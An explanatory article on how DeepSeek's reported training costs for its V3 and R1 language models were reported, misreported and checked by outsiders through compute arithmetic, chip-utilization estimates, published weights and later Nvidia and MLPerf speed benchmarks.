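# DeepSeek's reported training costs for V3 and R1, and how outsiders tested them

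## What DeepSeek reported and what was disputed

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and write text. In late December 2024, it released DeepSeek-V3 and reported that training the model took 2.788 million hours of chip time. It estimated the cost at $5.576 million, based on an assumed rental price for the chips. On 20 January 2025, it released R1, a second model built on V3. Both models scored close to the best American models on standard tests, while American companies were spending far more. A week after R1's release, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell sharply, and analysts were arguing over whether DeepSeek's figure could be true.

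DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. *What is DeepSeek and why is it disrupting the AI sector?* (Baptista, 2025), a Reuters explainer, names the fund's co-founder Liang Wenfeng as DeepSeek's controlling shareholder. High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates DeepSeek's spin-off from the fund to May 2023, while the BBC's company profile, *DeepSeek*, gives December 2023. On either date, High-Flyer already owned one of the larger private chip collections in China, and the two firms still share staff and machines.

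### V3, R1 and their training

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a language model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training gradually adjusts to store what the model learns. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a few of its parts, called experts, for each token. A token is a word or piece of a word, and engineers measure training text in tokens. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, called its active parameters, and this number largely determines the amount of calculation. Engineers count calculation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it.

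DeepSeek trained V3 in three stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest, the model learned to predict text by training on 14.8 trillion tokens. The result is called a base model. DeepSeek then extended V3's context, the length of text it can handle at once, to 128,000 tokens. The last stage, post-training, combined fine-tuning on chosen examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training adjusts it toward those that earn a reward.

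DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, so the cost of producing R1 from scratch includes V3's pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a preprint (a paper posted before a journal reviews it), describes putting that base model through much more reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics, coding and logic problems with checkable answers. This produced a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 39.2 percent for V3 and 79.2 percent for OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

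DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which are graphics processors (GPUs) that perform many calculations at once. Nvidia designed the H800 for China after American export rules of October 2022 barred it from selling the H100 there. The H800 matches the H100's speed in AI arithmetic but has slower links to other chips, a disadvantage when thousands of chips training one model must keep exchanging results. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the US Commerce Department noticed this gap in its rules within a month but took until October 2023 to ban the H800 too.

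A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. Chips spend much of that time waiting for data, so the same number of GPU-hours can yield very different amounts of training. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own calculations.

### The cost table

DeepSeek gave the cost of V3 in a table of three stages and a total:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
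|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining makes up about 96 percent of the total. DeepSeek also reported that pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on the 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take exactly the 2,664,000 GPU-hours in the table, or about 55 days. On its own, this consistency is weak evidence that the figures are true, because they all come from DeepSeek.

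DeepSeek's factual claim is that the training took 2.788 million GPU-hours. It calculated each entry in the dollar column by multiplying the hours by $2, its assumed hourly price for renting an H800. The $5.576 million total is therefore an estimate of what a customer would have paid to rent the same chips for the same time. At $3 an hour, the estimate for the same training would have been $8.364 million. DeepSeek did not pay this amount, because it did not rent the servers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*.

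Those hours cover only the final run, which produced the released model. Directly below the dollar total, DeepSeek's engineers wrote that it left out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment changes one design choice to measure its effect, and a laboratory may run hundreds before it settles on a design. The table has no line for salaries either. DeepSeek disclosed the exclusion, but it was easy to miss. The report's abstract gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3's "full training" without the caveat, and the sentence just before the caveat refers to "total training costs".

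### From the report to the market

On 26 December 2024, the software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, called the training cost by far the most interesting detail of DeepSeek's V3 report. He compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model from Meta, which had used 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3, on a similar amount of text. Willison also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, who said people had thought such ability required clusters of around 16,000 GPUs. Karpathy treated the claim as provisional and wanted to see further tests of V3.

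This early coverage began to omit the caveat. InfoQ's *DeepSeek Open-Sources DeepSeek-V3, a 671B Parameter Mixture of Experts LLM* correctly assigned the hours and dollars to V3 but did not mention what they excluded. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute Ai2, called the final-run figure useful for judging how efficiently V3 learned but "deceptive" as the price of the model. After a reader prompted him, he added a note that DeepSeek had stated the exclusion itself and that his complaint was with the public reaction.

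Investors took little notice for almost a month. DeepSeek then released R1, and over the weekend of 25 January its chat app passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reported a loss of close to $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company and more than double the previous record. Broadcom, another chip designer, also fell 17 percent, and the Nasdaq index lost 3.1 percent. President Trump called DeepSeek's arrival a "wake-up call" for American companies. In November 2026, *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock* (Sen, 2026) still compared a bad session for Nvidia with that day.

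Investors sold because they feared that if a few million dollars' worth of chip time could produce a leading model, technology companies had ordered far too many chips. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor instead expected cheaper training to raise demand for chips. On the day of the crash, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, reminded readers that the cost figure had already come out with V3 over Christmas.

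Many reports still attached the V3 figure to R1. The BBC wrote that DeepSeek's researchers put R1's training cost at $6 million. Nover, in *What DeepSeek means for the US-China AI war*, gave the same sum as the cost of the computing power needed to develop R1, and Windows Central repeated the error in its headline, *DeepSeek's $6 million R1 cost-efficient model training might be a ruse*. Scientific American's *Why DeepSeek’s AI Model Just Became the Top-Rated App in the U.S* gave R1's cost as "less than $6 million" and kept that wording after an edit on 28 January meant to clarify the figures. The same article included an outside executive's guess that the sum might cover only the fine-tuning of an existing model, though nearly all of it was for pretraining.

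R1's preprint gives no GPU-hours, chip count or price. DeepSeek published a cost for R1 months later, $294,000 on top of V3's, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. If that is right, reports that gave V3's cost as R1's were only slightly off. It mattered much more that retellings turned the cost of one final training run into the price to "build" a model, in NBC DFW's word, and then into the price of matching an American AI company.

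In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei disputed the claim that DeepSeek could "do for $6M what cost US AI companies billions". The billions pay for years of research, staff and data centers. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek's, and was arguing for tighter chip controls, so he had reasons to play the achievement down. But he also made a like-for-like comparison, saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model he considered better than V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that measure, DeepSeek's final run was several times cheaper, far less than the thousandfold difference the headlines implied.

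### Three questions in one argument

On the day of the crash, McKenna (2025) asked in the headline of *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* whether the company's claims were too good to be true. People who answered yes or no were often answering different questions. These included whether the final run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, what the whole development of V3 and R1 cost, and which chips DeepSeek had. Answering one settles little about the others, and each requires different evidence.

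Outsiders can partly check whether V3's final training run took the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek released V3's weights, so anyone can count its parameters. The number of active parameters, the number of training tokens and the speed of an H800 give a rough estimate of the GPU-hours needed. As Amodei notes, though, outsiders can verify a model's size but not how much text it was trained on. Measurements of H800s in use and records of similar training runs also help check whether DeepSeek's implied utilization is realistic.

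Some doubters inferred V3's training compute from its test scores. As the research group Epoch AI describes their argument, Llama 3 70B used about twice V3's reported training compute and scored clearly worse, so V3 must have used more than DeepSeek reported. This is capability-based verification, which judges a compute claim by whether the model's measured abilities fit that much compute. The method is complicated by algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. RAND estimates that this compute halves roughly every eight months, so a newer model should beat an older one trained with equal compute. Distillation, training one model on text written by another, complicates the inference further because it can raise the student model's scores without the teacher's training compute being counted in the student's total. Stratechery thought DeepSeek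 had probably distilled American models but acknowledged that nobody knew for certain.

V3's total development cost can't be calculated from the model's size, because failed attempts and small trials leave no trace in the finished weights. The evidence consists of what DeepSeek has disclosed about its experiments, what other laboratories spend on theirs, and estimates of DeepSeek's payroll and hardware. Baptista quotes analysts at the brokerage Bernstein, who held that the total was unknown but much higher than $5.58 million. Patel and colleagues called the "$6M" headline plain wrong and compared it to quoting one item from a product's bill of materials as the price of the whole product. Both criticisms are compatible with every number in DeepSeek's table, because DeepSeek had excluded the costs that the critics said were missing.

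Outsiders disagreed about which chips DeepSeek had. Four days before the crash, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on television that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s and could not admit it because of the export controls. Wang gave no evidence, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Reuters asked. Thompson suspected the claim was a garbled version of an earlier estimate of 50,000 "Hopper" chips, a family that includes both the H800 and the H100. Relevant evidence includes shipping and purchase records, the dates of the export rules, reports from the chip trade, and design choices in V3 that make sense mainly for chips with slow links. The answer matters a great deal for export policy but less for the GPU-hours, because an H100 does the same arithmetic at the same speed as an H800, and a company that owns 50,000 chips may still train a given model on 2,048 of them.

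Amodei accepted $6 million as the cost of training one model but put DeepSeek's overall research spending much higher. He also repeated the reported figure of 50,000 chips, warning that nobody could be certain of it.

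## Checking the GPU-hours by arithmetic

Simple arithmetic gives an estimate of how many GPU-hours V3's pretraining should have taken. The amount of computation per token follows from how neural networks learn, but the speed an H800 reaches in practice is harder to determine. Analysts' estimates of V3's utilization from the same published figures range from 23 to 39 percent.

### Six operations per parameter

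A language model processes a token mostly by multiplying numbers by its parameters and adding up the products. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training then runs a backward pass, which traces the prediction's error back through the model. At each layer, it calculates how to change the layer's parameters and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6 per active parameter per token.

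Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the group's database of AI models, uses this rule and counts only the active experts in a mixture-of-experts model. For V3 it gives:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The rule leaves out part of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention compares tokens with one another, and the rule counts only multiplications by parameters. These comparisons take more computation as the text gets longer. V3 pretrained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so a token had about 2,048 others before it on average. In each of V3's 61 layers, 128 attention heads compare lists of 192 numbers and then blend lists of 128. The forward pass therefore takes 2 × 2,048 × 128 × (192 + 128), or about 168 million, FLOP per token in each layer. Across all the layers, the forward and backward passes together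 take roughly 31 billion FLOP per token.

The parameters themselves account for about 220 billion FLOP per token, so the full count is about 250 billion. DeepSeek's engineers give the same approximate figure for training on sequences of 4,096 tokens in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on V3's hardware that they presented at a computer architecture conference in June 2025. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, this comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth more than the simple rule gives.

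Even this count is slightly low because it leaves out a small extra module that DeepSeek trained together with V3 to predict the token after next. By the same method, the module would add about 4 percent.

The count per token also helps address a common doubt from January 2025. On the day of Nvidia's crash, The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* said its writers were "very skeptical" that DeepSeek had trained V3 from scratch on such a small cluster. They praised the engineering but wanted proof that clever adjustments could cut the hardware needed by a factor of ten.

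Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about eleven times as many GPU-hours as V3, mostly because it needs more arithmetic per token. It uses all its parameters for every token, and Zhao and colleagues put it at 2,448 billion FLOP per token, 9.8 times V3's figure. DeepSeek's chips therefore only needed to work about as fast as Meta's. The GPU-hours can't be used to judge whether a model that does so little arithmetic per token could score as well as V3 did.

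### From operations to chip speed

Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.59 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing the arithmetic by the time gives the speed that DeepSeek's figures imply:

3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 9.59 billion seconds ≈ 386 trillion FLOP per second per chip

An H800 has a peak speed of 989.5 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, the format most laboratories then used for training. V3's implied utilization is therefore 39 percent. According to Epoch AI's guide, large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent.

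The calculation can also be reversed to predict GPU-hours from an assumed utilization. Someone who knew V3's size, token count and chips but had never seen DeepSeek's cost table would predict 2.1 million GPU-hours for pretraining at 50 percent utilization and 3.5 million at 30 percent. DeepSeek's figure falls near the middle of that range.

Outsiders calculated the chips' utilization within days of V3's release. On 5 January 2025, a programmer posted a short script to do this, and *DPSKV3MFU* (feifeibear, 2025) gave a result of around 39.0 percent. *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?* (Baobao Algorithm Notes) went through the script's formulas layer by layer and got 37.2 percent, then 36.2 percent after correcting some units, and 39.0 percent with a simpler treatment of attention. Months later, the hardware paper reported 385 trillion FLOP per second per chip and a utilization of 38.94 percent.

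The programmer had only the December figures to work from, so the close match means that DeepSeek's later number is consistent with its earlier ones. The match would be stronger evidence if either set of figures had come from someone else.

### Why Epoch AI got 23 percent

Epoch AI ran the same check in January 2025 and got a utilization of about 23 percent. It used the same tokens and GPU-hours but differed in what it counted and what it divided by.

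Epoch AI used the simple rule, which leaves out the attention comparisons. This lowers the implied speed from 386 to 343 trillion FLOP per second, or 35 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak. Epoch AI then compared this speed with the chip's 8-bit peak, because DeepSeek had trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic. An H800 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so using the 8-bit peak halves the percentage.

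The remaining difference came from the type of chip. Nvidia sold the H800 as an SXM module, which sits on a board with fast links to seven others, and as a PCIe card, which fits an ordinary server slot. The Next Platform explained that Nvidia switched off some of the PCIe card's processing units and gave it slower memory. Epoch AI assumed PCIe cards, with an 8-bit peak of 1,500 trillion FLOP per second. The Next Platform assumed SXM modules, and Zhao and colleagues later confirmed that DeepSeek uses them. In December, DeepSeek had already described its chips as having 132 processing units, the full number for an SXM module.

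All of the following percentages describe the same 2.664 million GPU-hours:

| Operations counted | Peak speed used for comparison (trillion FLOP per second) | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 8-bit, PCIe: 1,500 | 23% |
| Parameters only | 8-bit, SXM: 1,979 | 17% |
| Parameters and attention | 8-bit, SXM: 1,979 | 19% |
| Parameters only | 16-bit, SXM: 989.5 | 35% |
| Parameters and attention | 16-bit, SXM: 989.5 | 39% |

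Comparing V3's training speed with the 16-bit peak overstates how efficiently it used the GPUs, because most of its multiplications ran in the faster 8-bit format. Using the 8-bit peak understates its efficiency, because DeepSeek kept attention and some other sensitive steps in 16 or 32 bits. The 16-bit peak is more useful for comparisons with other companies' runs, since Zhao and colleagues knew of no earlier large open model trained in 8 bits.

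Mixing the two conventions causes mistakes. Epoch AI's guide describes a second way to estimate training compute, which multiplies chip time by peak speed and by an assumed utilization. With V3's hours, the 8-bit peak and a utilization of 40 percent, that method gives 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about double the true count for a model of this size and token count. Epoch AI prefers counting operations wherever the architecture and the amount of text are known, because that avoids guessing the utilization.

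Unlike the doubters, Epoch AI concluded from its 23 percent figure that the reported numbers were, if anything, high for a model with V3's architecture. It saw more need to explain why the run cost so much than why it cost so little. Epoch AI had assumed PCIe cards, and redoing the calculation with the faster SXM modules strengthens its argument. If every chip had run at its 8-bit peak without pause, pretraining would have taken about 520,000 GPU-hours, a fifth of what DeepSeek reported. No real run comes near that, but it shows that the reported hours are within the hardware's limits. Anyone who calls them impossible has to argue that DeepSeek could not have reached 39 percent of the 16-bit peak.

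### Time spent moving data

A skeptic could make that argument, because mixture-of-experts models are awkward to train. In V3, 58 of the 61 layers have 256 experts each. A layer's experts are too large to fit together on one chip, so DeepSeek spread them over 64 chips in eight servers. Each token goes to eight of those experts, most of them on other chips, plus one "shared" expert that handles all tokens. The chips must send the token's data out and wait for the results before the next layer can start.

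Epoch AI estimated how long the chips would spend communicating. Each token's data consists of 7,168 numbers of 2 bytes each. Sending this data to eight experts in each of 58 layers, for 14.8 trillion tokens, means moving about 10²⁰ bytes. Epoch AI pessimistically assumed that all of it travels over InfiniBand, the network between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second for each chip. At that rate, the 2,048 chips would need 11 days and 7 hours just to send the data to the experts in the forward pass. Epoch AI estimated that with returning the results and the backward pass included, communication alone could easily take longer than the 55 days of the whole run.

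DeepSeek designed the model itself to reduce the traffic. Zhao and colleagues describe how V3 divides each layer's experts into eight groups of 32 and places each group on its own server. Each token can use eight experts from at most four groups. Its data is sent across the network once per server, so at most four times instead of as many as eight, and then reaches the individual chips over NVLink, Nvidia's faster connection within a server. DeepSeek also converted the outgoing data to 8 bits, which halved its size, but left the returning results in 16 bits to protect accuracy.

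These changes greatly reduce Epoch AI's estimate. If every token is sent to four servers, and the backward pass moves as much data as the forward pass, all the run's traffic takes about 17 days at 50 gigabytes per second. Zhao and colleagues treat 40 gigabytes per second as the realistic speed, which raises the time to 21 days.

Training time depends on the network as much as on the chips. The Next Platform strongly suspected that DeepSeek had only 100-gigabit-per-second InfiniBand equipment, a quarter of the speed that Epoch AI assumed. At that speed the same traffic would take about 67 days, so DeepSeek could not have trained V3 in 55. But Zhao and colleagues describe a 400-gigabit-per-second adapter for each chip.

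Three weeks of traffic would still have added to the GPU-hours if the chips had stood idle during it. DeepSeek's engineers had each chip work on one small batch of text while the data for another was in transit, so much of the communication happened during the arithmetic. They set aside up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage this traffic.

Thoresson (2025), in *DeepSeek FAQ*, repeated Ben Thompson's inference from that decision that DeepSeek must have had computing power to spare. The arithmetic partly supports this. Giving up 20 units takes away 15 percent of a chip's capacity and leaves far more than the 39 percent that V3 used. But a company short of chips would make the same sacrifice if its network were slowing them down, so the choice is better evidence of slow links than of spare computing power.

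The 8-bit arithmetic increases speed more directly, because smaller numbers take less memory and less time to move, and the chip multiplies them twice as fast. They are also less exact, and rounding errors can spoil a long training run. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek first tried the method on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, where accuracy stayed within 0.25 percent of 16-bit training.

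8-bit arithmetic doubles the H800's peak speed, but the actual gain is smaller. When the chip adds up a long row of 8-bit products, its fastest circuits drop some of the digits. DeepSeek preserved precision by scaling numbers in small blocks and moving partial sums to slower circuits. Moving the sums takes time, which is one reason V3 ran far below the 8-bit peak.

A cluster of this size could also have had too little memory to train V3. The model's 671 billion parameters take up about 1,250 gigabytes at 16 bits each, while an H800 holds 80, and training needs much more memory than the parameters alone. *Memory*, part of a 2026 series of posts on the engineer Edward Z. Yang's site, works through how to fit V3's training on chips of this kind. DeepSeek divided the model's layers into 16 successive stages on different chips, used low-precision formats, and recalculated some intermediate results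 instead of storing them.

### A check across two papers

The timings in DeepSeek's hardware paper provide a second way to calculate the GPU-hours, without using FLOP. To compare two network layouts, Zhao and colleagues trained V3 on 2,048 chips with each layout and timed the steps. In a step, the cluster processes one large batch of text and then updates the parameters. A step took 19.926 seconds with the layout DeepSeek had used for V3 and 19.946 seconds with the alternative.

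The December 2024 technical report gives a batch size of 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens for nearly all of pretraining.

- One step covers 15,360 × 4,096, or 62.9 million tokens.
- A day of 86,400 seconds has room for 4,336 steps of 19.926 seconds.
- The cluster therefore gets through 272.8 billion tokens a day, the same daily figure that Zhao and colleagues list.
- At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.25 days.
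- On 2,048 chips, 54.25 days make 2.667 million GPU-hours.

DeepSeek's cost table has 2.664 million, a difference of 0.1 percent.

Zhao and colleagues also break the step into its parts. The chips spend 13.95 seconds on forward and backward work that overlaps, 3.60 on forward and backward work that doesn't, 0.29 on updating the parameters, and 2.06 waiting for results from other stages of the model. These add up to 19.90 seconds, which matches the total to within rounding. The waiting takes up 10 percent of each step, which accounts for some of the missing utilization.

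This agreement is better evidence than the consistency within DeepSeek's cost table. The batch size and the step time were published about five months apart, and Zhao and colleagues reported the step time to illustrate a point about network wiring. If DeepSeek had invented the GPU-hours, its engineers would have had to make the later step time match them to within a fraction of a second.

They could have done so, however, since they had the earlier report. Even honest measurements of training speed also leave the length of the run unconfirmed. An hour of training is enough to time a step and establish how fast the cluster could train V3, but how long the training lasted also depends on the number of tokens.

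The 2.664 million GPU-hours match DeepSeek's rate per trillion tokens exactly, which suggests that DeepSeek calculated the total by multiplying a measured speed by the amount of text, rather than recording the hours the cluster ran. If so, the total may leave out hours lost to breakdowns and restarts, and the cluster may have been busy for somewhat longer than 54 days. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of V3 because training had gone wrong, but that does not rule out hardware faults. Zhao and colleagues list broken connections, crashed servers and memory errors among the hazards of long runs, and they note that such failures often force restarts.

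### What the published weights confirm

DeepSeek released V3's weights, the trained values of its parameters, with a configuration file that lists the model's dimensions. Epoch AI used the file to quickly check the model's size. V3 has 58 layers with 256 experts each, and each expert consists of three grids of 2,048 by 7,168 parameters. The experts therefore hold about 654 billion parameters in total, nearly all of the 671 billion that DeepSeek advertised.

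*An infra-oriented diagram of the DeepSeek-V3 architecture*, another post on Yang's site, puts the total at 671,026,419,200 parameters, excluding the extra prediction module. Yang got this number by comparing a tally of every component with the index of DeepSeek's published files. Of these parameters, 36,625,618,432 are active. Researchers disagree about whether the active count should include the tables that turn words into numbers and back, and Yang followed DeepSeek's practice of including only the output table.

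More than half of the active parameters, about 20 billion, belong to the eight experts that V3 selects for each token. About 11 billion more belong to attention. Multiplying the exact active parameter count by six and adding the operations for comparing tokens in attention gives the hardware paper's figure of 250 billion FLOP per token, so this part of the calculation no longer depends on trusting DeepSeek.

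The released files also fit DeepSeek's account of its methods. The configuration includes the limit of four expert groups per token, which has little purpose unless the experts sit on separate servers with slow links between them. DeepSeek published the weights as 8-bit numbers with a scaling factor for each block, as expected after 8-bit training. But a developer can also train a model in 16 bits and convert it to 8 afterward, so the file format is only weak evidence of 8-bit training.

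The amount of training text can't be determined from the weights, because training changes the parameters' values, not their number. The files would be the same size after 5 trillion tokens as after 30 trillion. They also don't record the training hours or the chips used. Epoch AI considered 14.8 trillion tokens reasonable and in line with other models of V3's scale. That makes the figure plausible, but it is a judgment based on similar models, not a measurement of V3.

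The token count matters more than any other input that outsiders have to take on trust, because the GPU-hours rise in direct proportion to it. If V3 had trained on twice as much text at the same speed, pretraining would have taken 5.3 million GPU-hours, and every check on the architecture and the step time would have given the same result. DeepSeek supplied all the inputs to these calculations except the chip's peak speed, which comes from Nvidia, and the architecture, which anyone can inspect. The agreement between them shows that the company's account is consistent, but doesn't rule out a careful fabrication.

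Outsiders can test the training speed more easily than the amount of training text. The Next Platform found DeepSeek's claim hard to accept without someone else repeating the training, and pointed out that a large American company could do that on 2,048 H100s in under two months. Testing only the speed would take far less time. At about 20 seconds a step, a similar cluster would run 300 steps in 100 minutes, long enough to see whether it could process 272.8 billion tokens a day.

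## Outside measurements and comparable training runs

Engineers at Nvidia have since run this kind of speed test on H100s, with half as many chips as DeepSeek used. Their best published result is 1,412 tokens per second per GPU, about 8 percent lower than the roughly 1,540 that DeepSeek's figures imply.

### Nvidia's speed tests

Nvidia maintains free software for training large models across many chips and uses V3 as one of its standard tests. Nvidia's *Performance*, a page of benchmark results for each software release, lists a September 2025 run of V3's architecture on 1,024 H100s at 1,297 tokens per second per GPU. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (Yan, Bai, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Nvidia's training library, is the source of the 1,412 figure. It also includes tests on the GB200 and GB300, two chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell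 generation. In June 2026, Nvidia reported a higher speed on the GB300 after further work on the software.

The last column of this table shows how long V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take at each speed:

| Source | Chips | Number format | Tokens per second per GPU | GPU-hours for V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 8-bit | about 1,540 | 2.66 million |
| Nvidia, September 2025 | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 1,297 | 3.17 million |
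| Yan and colleagues, March 2026 | 1,024 H100 | 8-bit | 1,412 | 2.91 million |
| Yan and colleagues, March 2026 | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 3,298 | 1.25 million |
| Yan and colleagues, March 2026 | 256 GB200 | 8-bit | 4,020 | 1.02 million |
| Yan and colleagues, March 2026 | 256 GB300 | 8-bit | 4,730 | 0.87 million |
| Nvidia, June 2026 | 256 GB300 | 8-bit | 6,338 | 0.65 million |

Only the H100 results bear directly on DeepSeek's claim, because the H100 does AI arithmetic at the same speed as the H800. At the March 2026 speed, V3's pretraining would have taken 9 percent more GPU-hours than DeepSeek reported. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would add about $500,000.

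The test matched DeepSeek's run in most of the ways that affect speed. Like DeepSeek, Yan and colleagues used sequences of 4,096 tokens, spread each layer's experts over 64 chips, included the extra prediction module, and used 8-bit numbers with a scaling factor for each block. Each step covered 8,192 sequences, or 8 per chip, compared with 7.5 per chip in DeepSeek's run.

DeepSeek had twice as many chips, and the speed of each chip tends to fall as a cluster grows. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball (2025) report that when Llama 3 70B trained in 8 bits, utilization fell from 38.1 percent on 64 H100s to 35.5 percent on 2,048. Going from 1,024 chips to 2,048 should therefore slow each chip by only a few percent. These measurements came from Nvidia's scripts on Nvidia's own cluster, so they are not independent of Nvidia.

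Nvidia's results also provide an outside count of V3's arithmetic, because they include both the tokens and the FLOP that each chip handled per second. Dividing the FLOP by the tokens gives 250 billion FLOP per token without the extra prediction module and 260 billion with it. The first number matches DeepSeek's own figure, and the second fits the estimate that the module adds about 4 percent.

On the GB200, V3 trained only 22 percent faster in 8-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit. If the gain on an H800 was similar, pretraining V3 in 16 bits would have taken about 3.2 million GPU-hours. So even if DeepSeek didn't really train in 8 bits, the true total would not be much higher than the reported one.

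V3's utilization of 39 percent also looks low compared with that of models without separate experts. Patel and Nishball report about 54 percent for Llama 3 405B in 16-bit arithmetic, on clusters of up to 2,304 H100s. Yan and colleagues found that matrix multiplication, the work GPUs do best, took about 70 percent of Llama 3 405B's running time but less than half of V3's. The rest of V3's time went to tasks such as sorting tokens by expert and moving them between chips.

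Speed tests of this kind are short and somewhat idealized. Nvidia's published scripts for V3 feed the model synthetic data, stop after 50 steps and time ten of them, which would take about four minutes on the H100s. Nvidia also forces the model to send equal numbers of tokens to all experts. In real training, some experts receive more tokens than others, and the chips that hold the less-used experts have to wait.

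### V3 in the MLPerf benchmark

A benchmark that uses real text offers some evidence on how much this matters. In May 2026, the industry consortium MLCommons described a new test based on V3 for MLPerf, its set of standard speed tests for AI hardware (MLCommons, 2026). Entrants start from an adapted copy of V3's published weights, train it on a public collection of web pages, and measure the time until its prediction error falls to a set level. Each step must cover at least 15,360 sequences, as in most of DeepSeek's run.

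MLCommons found that mixture-of-experts models distribute tokens unevenly among experts early in training. This phase would have taken up about half of such a short test, so the organizers adjusted the weights beforehand. More than 98 percent of the test then ran with the experts in balance. This suggests that Nvidia's forced balance doesn't inflate its speeds much except early in training, which would be a tiny share of a run lasting nearly two months.

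The results came out in June. According to MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), which prints statements from participating companies, the cloud provider CoreWeave finished in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300s, 3.09 minutes on 4,096 and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. CoreWeave says all three runs used 8-bit numbers. Google also entered the V3 test.

CoreWeave headlined its account "CoreWeave Trains DeepSeek-V3 Benchmark in Two Minutes", which is easy to misread as a claim about training V3 itself. The run used about 276 GPU-hours, roughly a ten-thousandth of what DeepSeek reported for pretraining. MLPerf entrants compete on the time to reach an error level, so their times don't translate directly into tokens per second. The entrants also used chips several times faster than an H800. The results show that other companies can train V3's architecture stably on thousands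 of chips, but they can't be used to check DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours.

### Faster links and newer software

Nvidia's H100 test had two advantages over DeepSeek's run. The first was a faster connection between chips in the same server, which Zhao and colleagues put at 900 gigabytes per second for the H100 and 400 for the H800. Nvidia's engineers used the faster connection to split the attention part of each layer between two chips, which must then exchange results constantly. DeepSeek avoided splitting layers this way in training because the H800's connection was too slow.

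The faster connection helps V3 less than you would expect from these numbers, because V3's experts are spread across eight servers and much of the traffic has to cross the network between them, where an H800 is at no disadvantage. The Nvidia cluster that Patel and Nishball describe has a 400-gigabit-per-second adapter for each chip, the same as DeepSeek's. Yan and colleagues estimate that with ordinary software, traffic between servers would take up nearly half of each training step on H100s. Software that moves this data efficiently, or runs calculations during the transfers, therefore matters more than the connection inside the server.

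Newer software was the other advantage. DeepSeek finished V3 by December 2024, while Nvidia's H100 results date from nine and fifteen months later. Between the two, the speed on the same number of H100s rose by 9 percent. Other models and chips show larger gains from software alone:

- Patel and Nishball report that 8-bit training of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, became 34 percent faster on 128 H100s during 2024.
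- V3's training speed on the GB300 rose by half in six months with Nvidia's own library, according to Nvidia.
- With TorchTitan, a training program from the developers of the widely used PyTorch software, the speed on the GB300 rose about sixfold.

Software that hasn't been tuned for V3 can be very slow. PyTorch engineers and the cloud company Nebius trained V3's architecture with TorchTitan on 256 B200s, another Blackwell chip, and started at 651 tokens per second per GPU. That is less than half of DeepSeek's speed, on much faster hardware. A company that tried to repeat V3's training in early 2025 with the software it had could easily have failed to match the reported GPU-hours and wrongly concluded that DeepSeek's number was false.

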